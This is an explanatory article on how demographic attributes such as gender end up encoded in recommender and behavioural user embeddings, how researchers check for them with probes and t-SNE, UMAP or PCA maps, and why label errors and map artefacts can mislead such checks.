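# Demographic clusters in user embeddings: how they are checked, what they show, and what they mean for privacy and fairness

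## User embeddings and how demographic information enters them

A user embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent one person. The model learns the numbers from what the person has done, such as rating films, clicking on pages, buying things and writing posts. Nobody decides beforehand what each number means. Training adjusts the numbers until they help with some task, usually predicting what the person will do next, and people who behave alike end up with similar numbers.

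Such a list can also contain information about a user's demographic attributes, such as gender, age group, region and, in some datasets, race or ethnicity. To check whether an embedding contains information about one of these attributes, researchers often use a method such as t-SNE or UMAP to reduce each user's list to a point on a two-dimensional map. They then colour the points by the attribute and look for patches of one colour. How informative the map is depends partly on how demographic information entered the embedding and who supplied the demographic labels.

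### The main kinds of user embedding

The classic kind comes from recommender systems. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the approach that they and other leading teams used in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Each user *u* gets a vector *p*ᵤ and each item *i* a vector *q*ᵢ, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The predicted rating is their dot product: multiply the numbers in matching places and add up the results. Training looks for the vectors that minimise, over all known ratings *r*ᵤᵢ,

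Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ)² + λ(‖*q*ᵢ‖² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖²)

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large numbers so that the model does not memorise the ratings it was trained on.

Newer systems replace the stored vector with an encoder, a neural network that computes the embedding from a user's history. *SAGA* (2026) describes one that reads a sequence of app actions and card transactions. Its last internal state serves as a frozen embedding, which other models take as input without altering it. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) covers encoders for the payment platform Alipay that learn from 30 to 270 days of behaviour from 100 million to 2 billion users. Companies reuse the embeddings widely, and *Rethinking User Encoders* (2026) lists recommendation, digital marketing and risk management among the uses. Any information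 about age or gender in the embedding therefore reaches teams that may never have handled the original history.

User embeddings can also be built from text. In the simplest method that Pan and Ding (2019) review in *Social Media-based User Embedding*, a program learns a vector for every word and averages the vectors of all the words a user has written. Other methods learn an author vector directly, by training it to help predict the author's words, or derive a vector from the user's place in a follower network. Likes can be used too. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a well-known study in which researchers compressed a table of 55,000 Facebook likes into 100 components and used them to predict users' characteristics, including age and gender according to Pan and Ding.

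*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists large language models among the systems that take user embeddings as input. An older design, described in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), turns each user's ID into a token, and the model learns a vector for the person much as it does for a word. Researchers have also trained per-user vectors on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies.

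### A factorisation in which gender is never an input

Suppose six people rate four films from 1 to 5. The recommender receives only the ratings. The table includes each person's gender only for the reader. Its last two columns show the embedding that factorisation produces for each person.

| User | Gender (withheld) | Old romance | New romance | Old war film | New war film | First number | Second number |
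|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bea | woman | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Cleo | woman | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dan | man | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Eli | man | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Finn | man | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each film also has a vector: (1, 1) for the old romance, (1, −1) for the new romance, (−1, 1) for the old war film and (−1, −1) for the new war film. Every film's average rating is 3, so a predicted rating is 3 plus the dot product of the user and film vectors. For Ana and the old romance, the prediction is 3 + 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which matches her actual rating. This formula reproduces all 24 ratings exactly. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of factorising a complete table, finds these two columns from the ratings alone, up to scale and sign.

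The first number is positive for every woman and negative for every man, though gender appears nowhere in the data or in the quantity that training minimises. The embedding includes this number because a preference for romances over war films is the largest pattern in the ratings, accounting for 70 per cent of their squared variation around the average. A recommender without it would predict these people's ratings badly.

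The number still measures taste. A woman who rated films exactly as Eli does would get the same embedding, and no later analysis of it could tell them apart. An embedding encodes gender only in the sense that someone could predict gender from it better than by chance. This information doesn't have to be in a single column, because rotating the user and film vectors together would spread the difference between the women and the men across both numbers without changing any dot product.

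Real catalogues produce similar patterns. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the strongest factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other. This description is their interpretation of the films' positions on that factor, so it is only indirect evidence about the users.

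Kozaczuk and colleagues supply a more general account. They treat each person's behaviour as a mixture of a few "behavioral modes", such as dog lover or binge-watcher, and show that when an embedding averages over a person's actions it comes out, in expectation, as a weighted sum:

*u* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*₁ is the typical embedding of behaviour in the first mode and *w*₁ is that mode's share of the person's activity. For neural encoders the formula is an approximation supported by experiments. Subtracting the men's average embedding from the women's leaves the sum of each mode's *d* multiplied by the difference in its average weight. If true-crime listening makes up 30 per cent of women's activity on some platform and 10 per cent of men's, the two averages lie 0.2 × *d* apart along the true-crime direction, and every other mode with unequal shares adds its own displacement.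 These displacements could cancel out, but there is no general reason to expect that.

### Why deleting the gender column does not help

When a recommender takes gender as an input, unlike the one in the example, the effect of removing it can be measured. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for a podcast recommender at Spotify, trained once with users' gender among the inputs and once without. A separate classifier, trained to predict gender from the user vectors, was right for 99.3 per cent of users when gender was an input and still right for about 82 per cent when it was not. The sample had equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time.

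A second test suggests that the remaining gender information comes from what people listen to. It replaced each user's vector with the average of the vectors of three podcasts from that user's listening history. A classifier given only this average predicted gender with 83.2 per cent accuracy when the recommender had received gender in training, and with 82.9 per cent when it had not.

Results for films and music are similar but weaker. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders Using Adversarial Training* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) starts from an ordinary recommender whose encoder receives only the list of items each person has consumed. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares correctly classified in each group. Because 72 per cent of the users in the film dataset are men, a classifier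 that always predicted "man" would score 72 per cent on plain accuracy but 50 per cent on balanced accuracy. Predicting gender from the embeddings gave a balanced accuracy of 69.8 per cent on the film data and 67.0 per cent on the music data.

Which films a person chooses to rate also carries demographic information, and a platform could delete every star rating and still have a record of who chose to watch what. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built two sets of embeddings for 943 MovieLens users, one from the ratings alone and one from the ratings together with the pattern of which films each person had rated. The combined embeddings predicted both gender and age significantly better than those built from ratings alone.

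Correlated behaviour is one of several ways a demographic attribute can enter a user embedding, and they call for different remedies. Sometimes the designers supply the attribute directly. Koren and colleagues describe a model that learns a vector for each gender, age group or postcode and adds it to the user's own vector, so a man and a woman with identical ratings get different representations.

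An attribute can also enter through the training objective, even when it is not an input. Benton (2018), in *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, trained networks to predict mental-health conditions, with gender prediction as an auxiliary task. Errors on gender raise the training loss, so training pushes the shared layers towards features that reveal it. For some current encoders, it is harder to judge how much demographic information the objective builds in. The Alipay encoder in *Query as Anchor* (2026) learns from users' future behaviour and from questions and answers about users written by a language model, so the amount will depend on what the questions are about.

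Dropping a demographic column from the input, or changing an objective that rewards demographic information, removes only that source of the information. The embedding can still encode demographics through behaviour that correlates with them, because its purpose is to predict behaviour.

### Where the labels come from

Every percentage above depends on data about users' genders. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* distinguishes self-identification, administrative records and inference from names or similar data as sources of this information. Self-identification is the best guide to how people see themselves, and MovieLens users stated their own gender and age. Many other datasets have no such field, so researchers guess the missing information.

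Demographic guesses based on names are good on average but much less accurate for some groups. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their gender. The tools were right for 91 to 95 per cent overall, but they failed on 13 to 19 per cent of names for Asian nationalities, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 per cent for European nationalities. Race is even harder to infer. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that a standard method that relies largely on surnames correctly classified 64.8 per cent of Asian men and only 55.2 per cent of Asian women. The paper traces much of the error to surnames that women took on marriage.

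Using human coders also causes problems. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) had annotators code the age, gender and race of 263 users of X and excluded anyone whose age was missing or uncertain, which probably left the people who are easiest to classify. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025), a procedure tried names first and used human coders only for unclear cases. It misclassified all 15 scholars who had described themselves as non-binary. The coders had recognised three of them, but the name-based step had already labelled everyone a man or a woman.

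How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors are random. Take two groups of equal size and a classifier that gets the true attribute right with probability *a*. If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong at random, the accuracy that researchers measure is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If *a* is 80 per cent and one label in ten is wrong, the measured accuracy would be 74 per cent. Differences between group averages are also multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so with the same labels they would appear four fifths of their real size. Random error therefore makes an embedding appear to contain less demographic information than it does, and on a map it scatters points of the wrong colour through each patch.

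The shrinkage can be severe in practice. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) guessed the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, and in some cases their addresses too, then compared the guesses with the race the voters had reported. With every tool they used, the guessed labels made the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration look 36 to 65 per cent smaller than it was. Wrong labels shrink the measured distance between two groups of embeddings in the same way.

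Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because they can produce a false finding. Gender API, one of the tools that Sebo and colleagues tested, tended to label Asian women as men. Suppose researchers use its guesses to colour a map of user embeddings that encode region but not gender. Some of the points coloured "male" would then cluster where the Asian users are, and a classifier would predict the "gender" label better than chance, so the researchers would report gender information that the embeddings don't contain.

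Leaving out the doubtful cases does not solve this either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that Pipal and colleagues also tested, was right for 89.3 per cent of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. Older Black voters were disproportionately left unlabelled, and the estimated age gap between White and Black voters was 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years.

Coarse demographic categories limit what can be learned from user embeddings, and guessing users' demographics more accurately does not remove that limit. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search and recommendation, counts 62 papers that treat gender as binary. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) also treats gender as binary, and it sorts countries into five classes. Name-based tools can hardly avoid a binary because, as *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference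 services* points out, first names themselves presuppose one. Two gender labels cannot show where non-binary users lie in the embedding space, and five country classes cannot show divisions within a class.

### Three separate questions

Even with perfect labels, the question "does this model know its users' gender?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a two-dimensional map of the embeddings shows clusters. The second is whether the full embedding, with all its dimensions, encodes the attribute. In the six-user example, these two questions have the same answer because each embedding has only two numbers and can be plotted directly. With a hundred numbers, the answers can differ. Researchers usually test the full embedding with a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the vectors, like the one Beattie and colleagues trained.

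A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Suppose each user embedding in the table had a third number, +1 for the women and −1 for the men, and every film had a zero in that position. The third number would encode gender perfectly, but the predicted ratings would not change.

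## How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map of embeddings

An embedding with a hundred numbers can't be plotted directly, so researchers need a rule that gives each user a position on a plane. t-SNE and UMAP, two of the most popular rules, place users with similar full embeddings near each other, but lose most of the information about longer distances. PCA, an older method, mostly preserves the longer distances but loses much of the detail about which users are most similar.

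### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It starts from the full embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of *n* users and turns the distance between user *i* and every other user *j* into a probability. (The letters *p* and *q* stand for probabilities from here on, and no longer for the user and item vectors of the Netflix formula.)

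*p*ⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The numerator is a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve centred on user *i* with width σᵢ, which is high for close users and drops quickly with distance. Dividing by the sum of the kernel's values over all other users makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the probability that user *i* would pick user *j* as a neighbour if users were picked in proportion to the height of the bell curve.

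For a user with three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and a kernel width of 1, the bell curve gives exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−8) = 0.0003. Dividing each value by their total of 0.742 gives probabilities of about 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005. The neighbour at distance 2 gets less than a quarter of the probability of the one at distance 1, and the neighbour at distance 4 gets almost none. Moving the farthest neighbour from distance 4 to 40 would barely change these probabilities, so most information about long distances is lost at this step.

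Each user has a separate kernel width, and a setting called perplexity determines it:

Perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ|ᵢ log₂ *p*ⱼ|ᵢ

*H* is the entropy of the user's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours, so a user with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30. In the example it is about 1.6, because one neighbour has most of the probability. Doubling the kernel width to 2 would change the probabilities to 0.543, 0.373 and 0.083 and raise the perplexity to about 2.5.

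The researcher chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program finds the kernel width that produces it for each user. A user with mainstream tastes, who has thousands of close neighbours, gets a narrower kernel than a user with unusual tastes. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexity values. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, a guide for biologists, Kobak and Berens (2019) report that much larger values, such as 1 per cent of the sample size, pull related clusters together but blur fine detail.

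These probabilities can be lopsided. A user with unusual tastes may have a mainstream user as nearest neighbour, while the mainstream user has hundreds of closer ones. t-SNE therefore combines the two directions:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*ⱼ|ᵢ + *p*ᵢ|ⱼ) / 2*n*

Each pair of users now has a single value, and the values for all pairs add up to 1. Every user's own probabilities went into the sum, so even an outlier keeps some weight. Without that weight, the outlier's position on the map would hardly affect the result.

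### From probabilities to positions

Each user also has a position *y*ᵢ on the map, and t-SNE measures the similarity of two positions with a different curve:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

t-SNE measures how similar two points on the map are using a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. Its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, so it falls off more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a flat map that reproduces short distances accurately doesn't have enough space for all the points at moderate distances. In ten dimensions, for example, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. If t-SNE also used a Gaussian on the map, many weak attractions would crush the points together in the centre and close the gaps between clusters.

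The heavy tails solve this by stretching distances. Suppose the map had to match only the three probabilities in the example, with the nearest neighbour placed at distance 1. The second neighbour would have to be at about 2.8 and the third at about 60, although their original distances were 2 and 4. On a real map, other users also affect where these points go, and a pair with a tiny probability has little effect on their positions. Still, the choice of curve creates some of the white space on a t-SNE map.

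To find good positions, t-SNE reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

*C* = Σᵢ≠ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

*C* is zero when every *q* equals its *p*, and it rises much more when the map separates close neighbours than when it puts distant points together. If two close neighbours have *p* = 0.1 and the map puts them far apart, with *q* = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. If two distant points have *p* = 0.001 and the map puts them together, with *q* = 0.1, the pair adds only about −0.005. This second mismatch still raises *C* indirectly, because the *q* values must add up to 1 and a larger *q* for this pair leaves less for real neighbours.

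The program lowers *C* by gradient descent, which means moving every point a little in the direction that reduces *C* fastest and then repeating. For user *i*, that direction is the opposite of

4 Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ)(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)(1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs. The spring between two users pulls them together if *p* is larger than *q*, which means they are too far apart on the map, and pushes them apart if *p* is smaller. Their experiments used 1,000 rounds of these moves. The formulas do not include gender, age or region.

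### Early exaggeration, starting positions and random seeds

For the first 50 rounds, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every *p*ᵢⱼ by 4, which they call early exaggeration. The *q* values still add up to 1, so they can't match the inflated *p* values, and the strongest attractions dominate. Close neighbours contract into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another into a better arrangement. The program then restores the true *p* values. Stronger and longer exaggeration produces more compact clusters with more white space between them.

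The final picture also depends on where the points start. The original method scatters them in a tiny cloud around the centre, using a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *C* has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small move can improve, and different seeds can lead to different minima. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little between runs. However, when Kobak and Berens ran t-SNE on artificial data with 15 groups in 50 dimensions, it showed all 15, but the positions of the well-separated groups depended mostly on the seed.

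Fixing the random seed makes such a map repeatable, but its layout is just as arbitrary. Kobak and Berens recommend starting from a PCA projection of the data instead. In their tests, this improved the large-scale arrangement, preserved near neighbours equally well and removed the dependence on the seed. The default has changed over time. *Statistical embedding* (2021) describes random starts as the norm for t-SNE, while *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that most implementations use PCA. Two published maps may therefore differ because they were made with different software versions.

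### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*, begins by linking each user to the *k* nearest others. The link from user *i* to user *j* has the weight

*v*ⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between users *i* and *j*, and ρᵢ is the distance from user *i* to the nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σᵢ so that a user's weights, which aren't probabilities, add up to log₂ *k*. For the user with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and *k* = 3, the weights are 1, 0.48 and 0.11.

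UMAP merges the two directions with *v*ᵢⱼ = *v*ⱼ|ᵢ + *v*ᵢ|ⱼ − *v*ⱼ|ᵢ*v*ᵢ|ⱼ, so weights of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. On the map, the similarity of two users is *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *a*‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²ᵇ). The numbers *a* and *b* follow from a setting called minimum distance, which controls how closely points can pack together. Setting both to 1 gives the same curve as in t-SNE. UMAP then reduces a cross-entropy:

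Σᵢ≠ⱼ [*v*ᵢⱼ log(*v*ᵢⱼ / *w*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log((1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) / (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ))]

The first part penalises separating linked users, and the second penalises placing unlinked users together. The program pulls linked points together and pushes them away from only a random sample of the others, because computing every repulsion would be slow. This sampling makes the result vary somewhat from run to run.

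In practice, t-SNE and UMAP are closely related. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, places both on one spectrum of attraction and repulsion. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters look tighter and more distinct. If a UMAP map shows more distinct clusters than a t-SNE map of the same users, that is therefore not evidence that the groups differ more.

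McInnes and colleagues argued that UMAP also captures more of the large-scale structure. Later work traced most of that advantage to the starting positions. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, an arrangement computed from the whole network of links. *Statistical embedding* reports that Kobak and Linderman found in 2021 that UMAP preserved global structure as badly as t-SNE when both started randomly, and that t-SNE with a PCA start did as well as UMAP with an informed one. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) also got substantially worse maps from randomly started UMAP, even after tuning. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) attributes this to the later moves, which adjust points link by link and so can refine a global layout but can't create one.

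### What PCA keeps

PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the direction in the full embedding along which users differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The map plots users along these two directions. For the six film fans in the previous section, the horizontal axis would be the preference for romances over war films, and the researcher could label it with its share of the variation, 70 per cent. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no such interpretation.

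PCA also keeps more of the large-scale geometry. On Kobak and Berens's artificial data, the rank correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map was 0.85 for PCA and 0.51 for t-SNE with default settings. But t-SNE preserved 13 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA preserved almost none.

PCA also preserves gradual differences between people better than t-SNE and UMAP do. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. PCA placed many Central and South Americans, who tend to have mixed ancestry, between the other groups. t-SNE and UMAP can place a person with parents from two continents inside a single cluster, which makes populations look more separate than they are. Both methods could likewise place users with mixed tastes inside one cluster instead of between two.

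A PCA map shows only two directions, which can leave out most of the variation. In the genetic data, they captured only 5.8 per cent of it, and some groups that overlapped on the map separated along the third direction. Overlapping colours on a PCA map are therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent from the embeddings.

### Which features of a map have meaning

The most informative feature of a t-SNE or UMAP map is which users are near each other, though this is more reliable for groups than for individuals. A map of 15,500 points that keeps 13 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours does far better than chance, but most of the points right next to a given user are not that user's closest matches in the original embeddings.

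The area of a cluster on the map is a poor measure of how varied its members are. Both t-SNE and UMAP adjust their scale to the local density, so they can draw a tight group and a loose one at a similar size. The gaps between clusters are also a poor measure of how separate the groups are in the data. Adding the same amount to every squared distance between data points leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when they are normalized. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that widely separated clusters on a map can come from barely separated data.

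The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning, because both methods use only the distances between points, so a rotated or mirrored map fits equally well. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving out tick marks and axis labels, which can lead readers to measure distances they can't interpret.

### The routine for checking users

To check for demographic clusters, a researcher maps a sample of users whose attribute is known or guessed, colours each point by that attribute, and judges by eye whether the colours group together. Van der Maaten and Hinton used labels in the same way for images of handwritten digits. They computed the positions without the labels, so the colours could serve as a check on the map.

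The researcher makes many decisions along the way:

| Choice | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Which users to include, and how many | Sets the mix of groups; with fewer than about 500 users, UMAP's approximations can spoil the layout |
| Distance measure | Decides who counts as a neighbour |
| Whether to reduce the embeddings with PCA first, and to how many dimensions | Removes noise, but also any demographic information in the discarded dimensions |
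| t-SNE, UMAP or PCA | Favours tight clusters or gradual change |
| Perplexity, or UMAP's number of neighbours | Brings out small groups or broad ones |
| UMAP's minimum distance | Packs points together or spreads them out |
| Starting positions and seed | Changes where clusters lie relative to one another |
| Which run to publish | Can favour the map with the clearest patches |
| Colours, point size and drawing order | Makes some groups more visible than others |

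The distance measure can matter even in the six-user example. Cleo is Finn's second-nearest neighbour by straight-line distance, but she is the farthest person from him by cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Her two numbers are exactly the opposite of his, so her vector points in the opposite direction.

Drawing order matters most when groups are unequal in size. In the film data of Escobedo and colleagues, 72 per cent of the users are men. If the program draws the men last, their points can cover many of the women's. De Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing larger groups first or randomising the order.

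Choosing among runs is harder to judge. Van der Maaten and Hinton defend picking the best of several maps because a visualisation aims to show the structure in the data at hand, not to predict new cases. That defence works when the rule for choosing the best map ignores the labels. *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1*, a brain-imaging paper, describes such a rule, which is to run t-SNE five times and keep the map with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence. A researcher who instead keeps the map that separates women and men most clearly has used gender to select the evidence about gender. That choice is tempting, since de Bodt and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer eye-catching maps and that visible separation between classes helps make a map eye-catching.

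The last step, judging by eye, has no agreed threshold, so two people can disagree about whether the same half-mixed patch of colours is a cluster. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the software version and settings, showing maps made with other methods or settings, and testing any pattern separately before drawing a firm conclusion from it.

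## What clusters on a map do and do not show

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will usually draw groups as islands if they are well separated in the full embeddings. But islands can also appear when the groups are barely apart, so a map that shows women and men as separate islands does not establish that their full embeddings fall into two separate groups. Groups that differ in the data can also look mixed on the map.

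### The case for trusting the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE inflates the attraction between neighbours. They assume that every pair of users within a cluster has a neighbour probability of at least

*p*ᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10*nm*)

where *n* is the number of users and *m* is the size of the cluster. This is about a tenth of what each pair would have if every user's probability were spread evenly over the cluster. If the links to other clusters are also weak enough, the cluster's points on the map contract exponentially fast into a small ball. The proof does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that random starting positions make this extremely unlikely.

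Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed that gap under a different set of conditions. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside. Their theorem covers clusters that are roughly round, which they define with two numbers, *b* and γ:

- No two members of a cluster have a squared distance below *b* / (1 + γ), and each member has more than half the cluster within a squared distance of *b*.
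- Members of different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log *n*) times the larger of the two clusters' *b* values.

With 10,000 users and γ = 1, the second condition requires a squared distance of about 10*b*, so the distance must be roughly three times what is typical within a cluster. t-SNE then makes every cluster visible with high probability. It can also separate much closer clusters. In one illustration, it separated ten round clusters whose centres were only half a cluster radius apart, while PCA merged them.

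Arora and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can reveal a group with the same average as another. They considered two round groups with the same centre, one 1.5 to 10 times as spread out as the other, and showed that the tighter group becomes visible. A cluster of men on a map therefore doesn't prove that men's average embedding differs from women's, because the men's tastes may just be less varied.

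Real data rarely meet the conditions of these theorems. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked several datasets with known clusters, and none met the conditions. In one collection of handwritten digits, 48 per cent of the pairs within clusters fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's threshold. t-SNE often draws good maps of handwritten digits anyway, so a map can be right even when the data don't meet the conditions and the theorem can't guarantee the result.

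The proofs also assume that the attractions are multiplied by a number that grows with the sample, such as *n*/10, which would be 100,000 for a million users. Standard software multiplies them by 12. Linderman and Steinerberger calculate that their result still covers the standard settings for up to roughly 20,000 points, beyond which the contraction slows down.

### Measuring separation with the silhouette score

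To compare the clusters on a map with those in the full embedding, researchers need a measure that works on both. A common choice is the silhouette score. For user *i*, let *a*(*i*) be the average distance to the other members of the user's own group, and *b*(*i*) the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max{*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*)}

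and the score for the whole dataset is the average over all users. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, around 0 when they are barely separated, and negative when users are closer to another group than to their own.

Cleo, one of the six film fans from the first section, has an average distance of 1.29 to the other two women and 1.74 to the three men, so her score is (1.74 − 1.29) / 1.74, or 0.26. The average score over all six people is 0.36. The first number in their embeddings completely separates the women from the men, but the average score is far from 1 because people of the same gender also differ a good deal.

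### How weak clusters become strong ones

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma use the silhouette score to prove that t-SNE exaggerates clusters. They show that for any dataset whose users fall into groups, and any fraction, such as one hundredth, there is a second dataset that has exactly that fraction of the first one's score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. For two groups of equal size, a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose score is as close to 0 as one likes.

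This happens because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's probabilities, as mentioned in the previous section. The table shows this for a user with three neighbours and a kernel width of 1.

| | Original data | After adding 100 to each squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1, 4, 16 | 101, 104, 116 |
| Distances | 1, 2, 4 | 10.05, 10.20, 10.77 |
| Heights of the bell curve | *e*^−0.5, *e*^−2, *e*^−8 | the same three values, each times *e*^−50 |
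| Neighbour probabilities | 0.817, 0.182, 0.0005 | 0.817, 0.182, 0.0005 |

Dividing by the total cancels the factor of *e*^−50, so the probabilities are identical. The perplexity is therefore the same too, and the program chooses the same kernel width. This happens even though the farthest neighbour is four times as far away as the nearest in the original data and only 7 per cent farther after the change.

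Such a shift would occur if every user had some trait that no other user shared. If each user has an extra coordinate that is √50 for that user and zero for everyone else, the squared distance between any two users rises by 50 + 50 = 100. If users in the same group were originally at distance 1 and users in different groups at distance 4, the silhouette score would fall from 0.75 to 0.07, while the map would stay the same. Random noise spread over many dimensions has almost the same effect on the squared distances.

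The order of each user's neighbours also stays the same, so guessing users' genders from their nearest neighbours would work equally well before and after the shift. The map misrepresents how far apart the groups are, but in this case it correctly shows that the embedding encodes gender. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant shift may be useful, because it can filter out noise.

They also tested this on measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. They built an "impostor" dataset that had much weaker clusters but a nearly indistinguishable t-SNE map. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, though it placed them differently. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact equality, but in experiments with 1,000 artificial points, data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

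Gaps can also appear on a map when the data have no separate groups. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) reports that t-SNE tends to tear a continuous surface where points are sparser than in the surrounding areas. If tastes changed gradually with age and a platform had few users in their forties, t-SNE might show younger and older users as two separate clusters.

### Small changes and extreme users

For some datasets, small changes in the distances between points can produce almost any map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance from one another, changed the distances by no more than about 1 per cent, and got very different maps depending on the change. They prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets with almost equal distances. They designed these changes deliberately, so the theorem doesn't mean that ordinary noise will turn one map into another.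 But this instability arises when distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data.

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. When the two centres are close together, the added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most other points, and t-SNE gives it probability that would otherwise go to their real neighbours. A PCA map of the same data hardly changed when the point was added.

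The effect was weaker on real text. Bergam and colleagues added 220 such points to embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which roughly halved the map's silhouette score. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could still change the shape of UMAP's clusters. A recommender that gave every new user the average embedding could create the same problem by accident.

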